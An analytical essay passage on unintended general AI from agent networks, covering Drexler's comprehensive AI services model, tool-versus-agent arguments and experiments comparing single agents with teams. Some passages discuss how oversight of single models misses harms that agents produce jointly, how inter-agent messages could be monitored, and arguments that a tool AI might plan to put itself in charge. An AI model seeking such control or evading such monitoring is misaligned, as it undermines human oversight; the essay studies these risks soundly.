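This is interesting evidence for unintended emergence, since a useful ability appeared that no one had asked for. But it could also be used to argue against the idea that general AI would emerge from a network of systems. The "society" was inside a single trained model, whose voices share all their knowledge and were shaped by the same training signal. If one model can produce this kind of discussion internally, there is less need for a group of separate products from different companies.

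Evans and colleagues imagine both at once. An agent with a hard problem would make copies of itself, give each a different part, and combine the results, and any copy that got stuck could do the same. The group would grow when the problem required it and dissolve afterwards. It would be very hard to list in an inventory of AI systems, because its membership might last only minutes.

The DeepMind Institute essay by Bratton and colleagues emphasises what holds such a group together. Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, quotes its remark that an agent "appears singular, but is a multitude", because the models, memories and tools behind it change with the situation. On this view, the collective intelligence would lie in the scaffold's rules and feedback mechanisms, and a well-organised group could often outperform a nominally smarter single model. It would hardly matter whether a person, an AI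 or a mixed group filled a given role, as long as the role worked.

If that is right, ability could grow through better rules alone, with no new model for anyone to notice, which supports the argument. But somebody usually writes the rules, which weakens it. Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, accepts the point about performance but rejects it for accountability. In Neely's view, anyone can fill the role, but a named person must own the system that fills it. That demand is reasonable in a single firm but harder to meet in a market, where the rules may be the sum of many contracts that different parties wrote.

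### What tests of single systems miss

The usual methods for making AI safe work on one model at a time. Developers train it on human judgments of its answers, watch its written reasoning and test it for dangerous abilities before release. Tomašev and colleagues point out that this suits a general AI built by one company, because there is a developer to do the testing and a release to delay. A patchwork has no such developer or release. An examiner who tested agents A to D one by one for the ability to write a financial report would fail all four, even though they can write one together. The examiner could also miss that the agents can together produce something harmful, if each agent's share of the work looked harmless.

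Evans and colleagues make a related criticism of training on human feedback, which they compare to a parent correcting a child. They doubt that it can scale to billions of agents. They argue that human societies don't rely only on everyone's good character, but also on courts and markets with defined roles. They add that policy built around a single enormous mind may be aimed at preventing "a technology that may never exist".

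Work on single systems is still useful. If most agents in a network run on a few models, then a repair to one model improves every agent that uses it, including agents the model's developer has never heard of. An agent that refuses its part of a harmful job can also stop the job, at least when it can tell what the job is for. Tomašev and colleagues keep the alignment of individual agents as one layer of their proposed safeguards. The premise is more defensible as the claim that single-system work misses the abilities and failures that exist only in combination.

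An even stronger reply comes from the patchwork paper itself, in which Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a multi-agent system may be a "more governable substrate" than a single powerful model. Nobody can yet read a model's internal computations with confidence, but agents in a network have to send each other messages, which an overseer can record, slow down or block. This works only if someone can see the messages. The insurer can log every exchange among its three hundred tools, but in an open market each firm sees only the traffic that passes through its own agents, and A2A lets every agent keep its inner workings private.

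## Drexler's model of general intelligence as a collection of services

In the thousand-task example, the network of 40 linked systems still couldn't do 50 of the tasks, because none of the systems had the necessary skill. The network could do those tasks too if one of its systems could build new systems. This idea is central to comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a model of general AI that the engineer Eric Drexler worked out in documents he shared between 2016 and 2018. He published them in 2019 as *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report of about 200 pages for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford.

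At the time, most researchers who worried about advanced AI pictured a single agent that rewrites itself and pursues its own goals in the world. Drexler thought they had based this picture on human minds. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) sees a parallel with Drexler's earlier work on nanotechnology, where Drexler argued for very precise manufacturing instead of tiny machines that copy themselves.

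### What counts as a service

A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program, with limits on the result, the resources and the time. Translating a contract qualifies because the task ends once the translation is delivered, unlike maximising a company's profits for ever.

In Drexler's model, a service can have broad knowledge and still do a narrow job. A translation service might know more law, chemistry and history than any human expert, since all of it helps with translating, but it would still be narrow AI if translation was all it could do. Drexler also separates learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well, and an expert who could no longer form new memories because of a drug would still be an expert. AI developers already separate the two when they train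 a model and then release a fixed copy that does its job without learning.

No single service needs every skill, but clients keep asking for new things, so the collection needs a way to acquire skills it lacks. Drexler identifies general intelligence with this open-ended capacity to develop new services. In the slides for a talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he wrote that the C in CAIS "does the work of" the G in AGI. Because the collection can make services it lacks, it meets the condition from the insurer's case that a composite system is general only if some part of it can build or train tools for new tasks.

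Drexler's model includes agents as products. A client might order one that drives a car or books a trip. But Drexler denies that an agent has to run the whole collection of services.

### An order for an imaging tool

Suppose a hospital wants a tool that spots wrist fractures on X-rays, so that radiologists see urgent cases first. Drexler lists the kinds of service that would handle such a request, and they might work as follows.

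1. A specification service talks to the radiologists. It asks whether the tool should cover children, and how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed fracture.
2. A design service proposes several designs, most of which reuse an existing image-recognition component.
3. A training service collects labelled X-rays and trains a candidate for each design, within a fixed budget of computing power.
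4. A testing service that had no part in the training tries the candidates on X-rays from other hospitals, while a rival service looks for ways to make them fail. It might discover that one candidate recognises the portable scanner that staff use for the worst injuries, and not the fractures.
5. The hospital approves one candidate, and a deployment service installs a fixed version of it.
6. A monitoring service compares the tool's results with patients' later diagnoses. It sends the errors back to the training service, which uses reports from many hospitals to produce the next version.

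The installed tool never changes itself, and it contains none of the machinery that built it.

### The research loop

Work on an order like this can produce software that is useful for later orders. If the training service needed a program that labels X-rays automatically, the next client with unlabelled images can use the same program, so the next tool takes less time to make.

Drexler extends the point to AI research as a whole. He argues that advances in AI let people automate human tasks bit by bit, and that the parts of AI research people still do are human tasks. Advances in AI will therefore let people automate those parts too, and each part they automate speeds up further advances. Anyone who accepts that AI could eventually do every human task already accepts most of this argument.

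The loop begins with basic research, which produces building blocks such as training methods and network designs. Developers combine these with older components to make products. Most products go to clients outside the field, but some are tools that help AI researchers find the next building blocks faster. Drexler's examples from 2017 are programs that searched for better network designs and training algorithms. People still had to define what the programs searched through, and he expected that work to depend on human insight for some time.

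No program in the loop has to rewrite itself. A program that finds a better network design adds to the field's methods without changing itself. Drexler gives a historical example in a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*. Training a neural network requires gradients, which show how to adjust each of its internal settings. Researchers once derived these by hand for every new kind of network, which was slow and led to many mistakes. Theano, an early software library, sped up AI research enormously by deriving them automatically, though it did not improve itself. It opened the field to far more people and, together with large datasets and faster chips, set off the boom in deep learning.

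Drexler concludes that AI could progress very rapidly without a self-improving agent, and that combining the abilities of a whole research community in one agent would only make those abilities harder to build.

### How much of this is unplanned

People make choices throughout the imaging example, but none of them has to want general AI, or even know how many other services exist. The radiologists want fewer missed fractures, and whoever ordered the labelling program wanted labels. If enough clients place enough orders, the collection's range could pass the threshold without anyone deciding that it should, and the result would be unaimed in the strict sense.

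The service that develops other services is harder to fit into this account. A company that sells "any tool you can describe" is plainly aiming at breadth, whether or not it calls the result AGI. Drexler describes this service as a pool of many cooperating services, so it could also widen one order at a time. But the wider it gets, the more likely its makers are to notice.

Drexler describes the model in his slides as "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". He thinks developers already build AI largely this way, and he recommends that they continue because it is safer. Under the patchwork hypothesis, by contrast, the unplanned route is mainly a danger to prepare for. In a later essay, *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation*, Drexler adds that as AI becomes easier to build, the important decision is what to build first.

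### What Drexler claims for safety

Keeping development separate from use helps with testing, because testers can examine a fixed product thoroughly before anyone relies on it. A system that keeps rewriting itself may soon differ from the one they tested.

Limiting each task is meant to address Bostrom's earlier argument that an agent with almost any open-ended goal would find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Drexler answers that a system with a limited job has no use for either beyond what the job requires. Optimising it harder only makes it waste less, which leaves its components no spare capacity to pursue power. This argument is convincing for the X-ray tool but less so for systems that plan or continue to learn while in use, as Rohin Shah (2019) objects in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*.

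Drexler also expects competing systems to check one another, with some proposing designs and others criticising them or trying to break them. This works only if the critics don't miss the same flaws as the proposers, which is doubtful now that most AI products are modified versions of a few base models. The small number of base models also makes their development easier to supervise.

Drexler doesn't claim that all this would make AI safe. Criminals could order harmful services, and companies could order addictive ones. A group of services might start to behave like a dangerous agent although nobody designed it to. Someone could also use the development services to build such an agent on purpose, and Drexler sees "no bright line between safe CAI services and unsafe AGI agents". The essayist Scott Alexander similarly writes in his *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence* (2019)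 that services might be safer and easier to control than general agents, but that malicious users and the difficulty of making AI serve broadly beneficial ends would remain problems.

### Whether unified systems would win

Ngo accepts that services will probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before any single system can do nearly all of those jobs. But he doubts that services will keep their lead, because he thinks powerful services are each hard to make safe and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

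Ngo gives his own essay as an example of a task that doesn't divide. While writing it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which drew on much of his general knowledge and changed as he wrote. It is hard to see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. Even when tasks do divide, people use the same mental faculties for most of them, so one system with those faculties may cost less than a hundred systems that each need them. Ngo objects to requiring that people understand what each module does, rather than to modules as such, because the most effective internal divisions may make no sense to people.

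Something also has to combine the services. An overseer that could direct them in any new task would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to follow long plans, so it would look a lot like the agent Drexler wanted to do without.

Drexler replied to this kind of criticism in emails that Shah published in part. He thinks unified agents seem simpler and more efficient only because their workings are hidden. An agent that can do everything must contain the equivalent of all the services, plus whatever coordinates them. This is a fair point about complexity, but it doesn't settle which arrangement performs better after training. Shah points to computer vision and language processing, where systems that learned a whole task from data overtook systems that engineers had assembled from parts. He expects services to come first, because they need less computing power, and integrated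 systems to replace them later. He is closer to Drexler on goals, and thinks even integrated systems may well specialise in bounded tasks, though he worries that training could produce an inner system with its own goals.

In the discussion below Shah's summary, Wei Dai raised the more practical problem that someone could connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, give the pair internet access, and have a general agent. Drexler hoped that people would have time to build defences with advanced services before dangerous agents appeared, but Dai saw no reason to expect that delay. Shah answered that people could at least inspect the plans, and that nobody would have trained the combined system to pursue a single long-term goal.

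Dai also asked what would happen if someone told a planning service to cure cancer. A time limit on the planning wouldn't prevent the plan from being catastrophic, which seems to me the most damaging objection to the claim about bounded tasks. Peter McCluskey suggested that Drexler would want people to break "cure cancer" into narrower jobs first, but in *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019) he admitted he found it hard to model how CAIS would handle the case.

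### Tools and agents

In an older debate about whether AI should act at all, Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" in 2011. His example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it but leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. An agent would also drive the route.

Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that competition will push tools towards becoming agents. A person who has to approve every step slows the process down, and Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the limit. If a machine takes over a share p of the time a job takes, and does that part s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

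1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If human approval takes half the time a task needs, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed of the work. People may also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later the programs suggested the moves and people picked among them. From around 2007, players increasingly lost because of human errors, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

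Branwen also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to learn from, or how long to work on a hard question, gets more out of the same resources. And since an agent can always choose to do nothing, it should never do worse than a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when not to act. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that if someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal, the plan may well be to put the tool in charge, because the tool is the most capable resource its owner has.

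Branwen was right that people would want agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that laboratories build agents because users want them and building them makes business sense. But this is a stronger objection to Karnofsky's view than to Drexler's, because an agent that repairs a program and then stops is a service by Drexler's definition. Many of the useful actions on Branwen's list, such as choosing training data and searching for better network designs, are also part of AI development, which Drexler already assigns to services.

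Pressure towards open-ended goals would be a more serious problem for the model. Ngo suggests it could arise once a chief executive can't improve on an AI system's strategic advice. The company would then have little reason to keep the executive, and the system might end up with an instruction such as "maximise shareholder value". Drexler agreed with Ngo that this would be dangerous, and considered it more relevant than other threats.

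Drexler's report nonetheless gives a reason to think that people will keep control of strategy. Companies and armies may let AI make decisions that require fast reactions, but strategic decisions are slower and have higher stakes, and people have time to judge the advice they get. The chess example suggests that time is not enough if the person's judgment is worse than the machine's. McCluskey considers military AI especially risky because the incentive to get ahead of rivals is so strong.

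### Drexler's later revisions

Drexler's report came out a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. In 2023 he reviewed the report section by section and thought its account of how AI develops had held up well, although he had not expected anything like language models. He had imagined specialised systems behind specialised services. Instead, one general-purpose model could translate, write code and answer medical questions, and developers could adapt it to a particular job with extra training or just instructions. He thought this showed that general abilities make it easier to specialise.

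The report had argued that a single general agent would be much more complex to build than a set of services. Drexler conceded that language models weakened this argument considerably, because they combine many skills in one system. General agents now looked easier to build than he had thought, and he expected people to build them. He was not at all reassured that a language model can play almost any character, including one that seeks power. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unified agents would be more valuable than well-organised teams of task-focused ones.

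In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, written around the end of 2025, Drexler describes intelligence as a resource rather than an entity. He proposes organising AI the way people organise a space programme, which can send spacecraft to the Moon even though nobody in it understands all of it. Competing systems would draft plans, and people would choose among them with advice from other systems. Specialised systems would then carry out limited tasks while monitors looked for problems. He sees the spread of orchestrators and "agentic" workflows as a sign that AI is moving in this direction, because they organise work on particular tasks rather than setting systems free to pursue their own aims.

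This description fits an agent that spends an hour on an insurance claim, but it fits less well as jobs get longer. The best agents can now finish software tasks that take a person about a week. If a job ran for a year and involved recruiting other agents, its formal limits might not constrain it in practice. Ngo warned in 2019 that "service" could become too fuzzy a concept for much more powerful AI, and longer jobs make that warning more pressing. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a largely admiring essay, lists when people might still want agents among the questions Drexler has left underexplored.

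### How much of AI research is automated

The research loop is the easiest part of the model to check against evidence. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code the company published in May 2026, according to *What does "recursive self-improvement" mean for the technology?*. Before Anthropic launched its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI and that this speeds up its work. But no system can yet design and develop its own successor without people. The company doesn't regard that step as inevitable, but thinks it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

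Amdahl's law implies that even this much automation might speed up development only a little. Suppose that programming takes up 30% of the time needed to develop a new model, and that AI does four-fifths of the programming instantly. Development would then take 24% less time, making it only about 1.3 times as fast. Researchers might spend the rest of the time choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and working out what the results mean.

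*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that most existing evidence on automated AI R&D comes from capability benchmarks, which may not reflect how much work AI does in practice. The paper proposes measures that would also track whether automation speeds up AI capabilities more than safety research. Experts disagree about where this automation will lead. Some see signs of full automation and rapid acceleration, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report by the research centre CSET on a workshop it held in July 2025.

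So far Drexler has been right that AI research would become automated piece by piece, and that this wouldn't require a system that rewrites itself. Developers still train, test and release each new model as a separate product. He was mostly wrong to expect that a range of specialised tools would do the research. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from February 2026, describes OpenAI's plan for hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns". Drexler also saw surprisingly little practical reason to build general agents, but leading laboratories now build them on purpose. He did predict that people would probably build AGI anyway, because so many dreamed of doing so. Automated AI research is therefore a weak example of general AI emerging unintentionally, since the companies that run it want it to produce more general AI.

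Automating research and development may also never make the collection of services comprehensive. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that such automation is not sufficient for superintelligence. One difficulty is that a service that develops other services must be able to test whether they work. It can check a tool that detects wrist fractures against later diagnoses. METR found that models are worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and a service trying to improve them at this would have no comparable record to check against, which faster development wouldn't change.

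## Experiments on whether groups of AI systems outperform a single one

The claim that linked systems can do what no member can do alone is the easiest premise behind unintended general AI to test. Researchers can give the same tasks to one agent and to a team, and count how many each completes. But a team of four usually does several times as much computing as one agent, and a single agent would probably do better if it could think for longer. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about teamwork unless both sides get the same amount of computing power.

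### One agent against four kinds of team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison so far. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. They tested each model alone and in four kinds of team, which gave 260 configurations after Anthropic withdrew one of the models partway through. Every configuration had the same tools and instructions, and a budget that averaged about 4,800 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) per attempt.

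In an independent team, the agents never exchange messages, and a program joins their answers end to end. In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides the task and checks the results. The members of a decentralised team debate the task until they agree. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its members can also exchange messages with one another.

The table shows how often single agents succeeded, and the relative change when the same models worked in teams.

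| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Repairing real software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
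| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Success in financial analysis rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, while success in Minecraft fell from 56.8% to 17.0%. The average effect across all tasks and teams was −0.3%.

A financial question splits easily into parts that several agents can research at the same time. One can read about regulators while another goes through company filings and a third looks at operations. A single agent has to research these one after another, and in the experiments it tended to search too narrowly.

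Minecraft is different because each step depends on the one before. To make a wall out of diorite, a kind of stone, a single agent looks up the recipe, puts six blocks on the crafting grid and crafts the wall. The centralised team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents. Only the crafting needed its own agent, and the messages about the other two jobs used up tokens that the agents needed for thinking.

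This agrees with the thousand-task calculation, in which linking systems helps only with tasks that break down into parts the members can already do. But the calculation assumed that linking never does harm, and the Minecraft results show that a team can fail at tasks its members could have done alone.

### The 45% threshold

Using a team tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded about 45% of the time. A plausible reason is that coordination takes about as much effort on easy tasks as on hard ones, while easy tasks leave less room for improvement. The results in the table mostly fit this pattern, although debating teams did slightly better than single agents on office work, where single agents succeeded well over 45% of the time.

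Kim and colleagues derived the threshold from a statistical model that predicts how well a configuration will perform. The model explains only about 37% of the variation among configurations it wasn't fitted to (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A much simpler version, which uses only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains almost as much (R² = 0.360), so the detailed measurements of coordination add very little. The full model is more useful for choosing between arrangements, and picked the best one in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 54% for a model based on ability alone.

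The evidence for the threshold is also weaker than the figure of 260 configurations suggests. The configurations cover only six sets of tasks, and results within a set aren't independent. When Kim and colleagues accounted for this, the effect that produces the threshold was no longer statistically significant. The main result that still held was that tasks which suit a single agent also suit teams. The paper presents this as confirmation that the benefit of teams runs out, but it doesn't seem to show that.

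Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer service. A simulated customer asks an airline, a shop or a phone company for help, and the AI has to solve the problem while following company policy. They compared a single agent with a team of agents, in which an orchestrator talked to the customer, another agent worked the database and a third advised on policy. They registered their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 conversations. Of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed their basic technical checks, the team did worse than the single agent in 12 and tied in one. In the main analysis, the team scored an average of 28 percentage points lower.

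In two of these combinations the single agent scored clearly below 45%, so the rule predicts that a team would help. Instead, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agent. With no limit on its budget, the team matched the single agent in one combination, using 5.5 times as many tokens, but still scored 10 points lower in the other.

The team had a serious handicap, though, because its orchestrator never saw the technical descriptions of the database tools. It ordered actions that didn't exist or got the details wrong. When it ordered a change to a record, the database agent carried out the order exactly as written only about a quarter of the time. A repair raised this to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi didn't rerun the experiment, and a better-designed team might lose by much less. Still, the handicap isn't entirely artificial, because A2A lets agents keep their tools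 private. An orchestrator on an open network would often have to delegate work without knowing exactly which tools the other agent has.

Yang and Shi also describe a statistical bias. If a single agent happens to score below its real ability in a test, the team's gain over it looks larger than it is, and if the agent scores above it, the gain looks smaller. So gains will seem to shrink as single agents improve, even if teams help strong and weak models equally. To avoid this, Yang and Shi measured each model's ability on the other two companies' tasks, but then they couldn't tell whether the gain depended on ability.

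The 45% figure is therefore a rule of thumb for the kinds of task Kim and colleagues tested. It is also subject to change, because their strongest models were GPT-5 and others from 2025, and newer models do far better on many of the same tasks.

### Errors without a checker

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, debating teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralised teams 4.4 times.

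These figures are estimates of how much extra work results from failures of coordination, based on the tokens the agents wrote. They don't show that independent teams make seventeen times as many mistakes. Independent teams failed 63% of their tasks and single agents failed 53%, so the teams' failure rate was about 1.2 times as high. The amplification figure also didn't help to predict success once the statistical model accounted for the other measures of coordination.

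Single agents overlooked something they had already established in roughly 16% to 25% of cases. The rate was lower in a centralised team, at 8%, because the orchestrator compared the results before combining them. But teams also misread messages and gave two agents conflicting jobs. These errors were much more common in hybrid teams (12.4%), where instructions could come from several sources, than in centralised teams (1.8%).

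Kim and colleagues deliberately kept the independent teams weak, without even a vote on the answer, to see the effect of parallel work by itself. Most engineers would add at least a vote, so the figure of 17.2 is closer to a worst case than to a typical one.

Checking uses many tokens. Per thousand tokens, single agents completed about three times as many tasks as centralised teams and five times as many as hybrid ones. This is hard to reconcile with equal token budgets, and Yang and Shi think the budgets were matched less closely than in their own experiment. Centralised teams averaged 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for single agents, and Kim and colleagues don't describe a hard limit on tokens. If the budgets were unequal, the difference probably favoured the teams, which makes their lack of an average gain look worse.

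### What a message leaves out

An agent in a team often works from a short message about what another agent found, without seeing everything that agent read. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use a theorem called the data-processing inequality to explain the cost. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent has in front of it, and M a message based on C. Then

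I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary of some notes can lose information about the answer but can't add any. An agent with the full notes could always write the same summary and answer from that, so in principle it does at least as well as an agent that has only the summary.

Under the theorem, the single agent has an advantage only if it uses its notes well. Real models overlook things in long or cluttered documents, so a second agent that removes the clutter can help.

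The argument also holds only if the message contains nothing the single agent couldn't have seen. That is true of copies of one model working on one question, but much less so of agents in a market. When an insurer's agent asks a garage's agent what a repair will cost, the answer comes from records the insurer never had, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer a single agent.

Tran and Kiela tested their argument on questions that require several linked facts, such as the birthplace of the founder of the company that made a certain product. They gave single agents and five kinds of team the same number of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. With 100 tokens, too few to reason properly, debating teams averaged 37% and single agents 29%. With 500 tokens, the averages were 38% and 39%. At every budget above the smallest, a single agent was the best or statistically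 tied with the best.

This is good evidence that many reported advantages of teams came from thinking for longer, but it is weaker evidence about work like the financial analysis, where agents must gather information before they can reason about it.

### Adding agents one at a time

Kim and colleagues also varied the size of some teams from one agent to nine. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, did best with seven agents, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five. The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues estimate that ten agents would need about 157 turns, compared with seven for a single agent. If the budget is fixed, this leaves each agent little for its own part of the task.

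How soon this happens must depend on the token budget, and 4,800 tokens is a small one. In the customer-service experiment, GPT-5 mini wrote between 14,000 and 26,000 tokens per conversation when it worked alone. A team with a larger budget could presumably add more members before messages crowded out the thinking, but it would eventually have the same problem.

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, June 2026) tested groups of one to eight copies of a model that discussed exam questions. Small models only got worse as the group grew, while large ones often improved at first and then declined. To check whether the longer transcripts of bigger groups were confusing the models, Li and colleagues padded every transcript to the same length with filler, and the rise and fall remained. In abstract algebra, one large model scored 60.8% with two agents,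 72.5% with four and 64.7% with eight. But each group answered only 17 questions per subject, three times each, so the drop from four agents to eight amounts to four answers out of 51.

The transcripts help explain what went wrong. One question was about Aristotle's notion of incontinence, which means doing something despite knowing it is wrong. Groups of two or three agents stayed on the subject, but groups of four or five filled the transcript with apologies and praise, and some members confused the notion with a different Greek term. In a group of eight, so many agents repeated the right answer that they outweighed the mistake. Li and colleagues don't count this as collective intelligence, because it worked only where most copies already knew the answer.

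In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic set of 89 tasks, which an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. They started with a single agent, then added a tester and a summariser, and later an explorer, an approver and others.

| Agents | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.6% | 9.7% |
| 3 | 34.1% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 34.8% | 10.5% |
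| 7 | 31.5% | 10.5% |

The weaker model, GPT-5 nano, hardly benefited from working in a group. GPT-5 mini did benefit, but the budgets weren't equal, and even three agents wrote about twice as many tokens as one. Time limits partly explain the decline at seven agents, since they stopped about 50 attempts per run, compared with three for the single agent.

Sander and colleagues suspect that checking helped less than it should have because later agents tended to accept the earlier agents' view of the problem. If the tester shares the solver's misunderstanding, the approver has little reason to object. This is the weakness of copies discussed earlier, and it means that the "very good checker" in the reliability table may be hard to get from the model that made the mistake.

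The five-agent team scored 71.5% when it ran on a newer model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Changing the model added about 37 points, compared with five from the best change in team size.

### Why specialists might still win

None of these teams had members with very different skills. In *Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (2026), Liao, Li and colleagues make a theoretical case for teams of specialists. They argue that real-world tasks fall into separate families, each much simpler than the whole, and that a single model has to compromise between them. A team of specialists avoids this compromise if something sends each task to the right one.

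Simplicity here means low dimension, where dimension is roughly the number of independent features a learner has to take into account. A single learner facing a problem of dimension D needs a number of examples proportional to ε^(−D) to get its error down to ε. K specialists, each facing a problem of dimension d, need about K^d × ε^(−d) examples in total. If the target error is 0.1, the whole problem has dimension 10, and each of 10 specialists has a problem of dimension 3, then, leaving out constants, the single learner needs ten billion examples and the specialists need a million.

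The comparison is rather unfair to the single model, because the specialists are given the division into families and the single model has to learn without it. Many large models already use a design called mixture of experts, which sends different inputs to different internal parts, and Liao and colleagues accept that it follows the same principle. One company could therefore get much of the benefit inside one model, without a network.

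Choosing the right specialist also gets harder as the number of specialists grows. Liao and colleagues conclude that there is a best number, beyond which mistakes in choosing outweigh the gains from adding more. Their formula doesn't quite support this, because as written, the specialists' own errors also increase with the number of specialists, unless dividing the work further makes each piece simpler.

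They concede that multi-agent systems often fail but blame poor design, since most current systems follow a fixed sequence of steps that people wrote in advance. They may be right, but this explanation makes the theory difficult to refute, because its supporters can blame any bad result on a badly designed team.

A similar objection to the experiments is that the agents were instructed to cooperate but not trained to. Developers could train a whole group together and reward it for the joint result, so that agents learned what to pass on and when to leave a task to another agent. Experiments with prompted groups would then underestimate what trained groups can do. Developers may soon have strong reasons to train groups this way. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that the technology for doing research in parallel may matter much more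 than it does now if automation makes research effort grow extremely quickly.

This possibility does not fit easily with the idea of *unintended* general AI, because training agents to work together is a deliberate project, and whoever pays for it presumably wants a more capable group. It would support that idea mainly if developers taught a general-purpose model to cooperate for some ordinary reason, and agents built on that model then turned out to work well with unfamiliar agents.

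### More speed or more intelligence

Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents mostly add speed. They can get through many problems faster, but they do much less to make harder problems solvable.

Naam compares the measured gains from parallel agents with the gains that some forecasts of runaway AI progress assume. He puts the curves on one scale by counting each curve's improvement from one agent to ten as one unit. The measured gains on harder problems fall off very quickly and may stop. At a billion agents, the forecast gains are orders of magnitude higher. Nobody has run a billion agents on one problem, so that end of the graph is extrapolation, and Naam acknowledges that he has less experimental data than he would like. He also cites figures from OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose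 only 1.6-fold. These figures cover AI use in general, so they support his point about diminishing returns more than his point about teams.

Noah Smith, who republished the essay on his blog, found the argument interesting but wasn't sure how much it matters while the models themselves keep improving steadily. His reply is reasonable about the pace of AI progress. It also gives some support to critics of the patchwork hypothesis, since the progress he points to comes from better single models.

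The line between speed and intelligence is less clear when a computer can check the answers. Suppose that each agent has a 1% chance of solving a problem, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of a hundred agents solves it is 63%:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

The group can then solve a problem more often than not, even though almost every member fails it. If each agent has no chance of success, a million agents do no better than one. Copies of one model also tend to fail together, so the true figure is lower than the 63% expected from independent attempts. But mathematical proofs are easy to check, and large teams of agents have solved open problems in mathematics.

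Amdahl's law limits the speed as well. If 5% of a job has to happen in sequence and n agents share the rest perfectly, the speed-up is

1 / (0.05 + 0.95/n)

If a job takes one agent 100 hours and five of those hours are sequential work, ten agents sharing the other 95 hours are 6.9 times as fast as one, a hundred are 16.8 times as fast, and a thousand are 19.6 times as fast. No number of agents can be 20 times as fast, because the five sequential hours remain.

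The formula leaves out the time agents spend on coordination, so real teams do worse than it predicts. But it applies to a single job of fixed size. An insurer with a thousand agents would probably use them to settle a thousand claims at once, since one claim rarely has to wait for another. Research is harder to divide this way, because the choice of the next experiment often depends on the result of the last.

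Neither Naam's argument nor Amdahl's law settles how broad a network's abilities could become. A network that could do every task people routinely do would be general even if it were slow.

### From small teams to open networks

Matching budgets is the right way to test whether teamwork is efficient. But a network that could do things none of its members can would have a collective capability even if it needed five times the budget. Efficiency matters more for the premise that companies will link systems because it is profitable. The results of Kim and colleagues and of Tran and Kiela therefore count more against the incentive to build such networks than against the possibility of a collective capability. Yang and Shi's results count against both, since their team of systems didn't clearly outperform a single system even with an unlimited budget.

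Average success rates are also a poor measure of collective capability, because a team that raises success from 35% to 63% may be doing tasks that no single agent could do, or just doing more reliably what single agents sometimes manage. Sander and colleagues come closest to distinguishing these possibilities. Their three-agent team, running on GPT-5 mini, solved eight tasks that the single agent failed in all three runs. But each system succeeded every time on fewer than half of the tasks it solved at least once, so some of the eight were probably due to chance.

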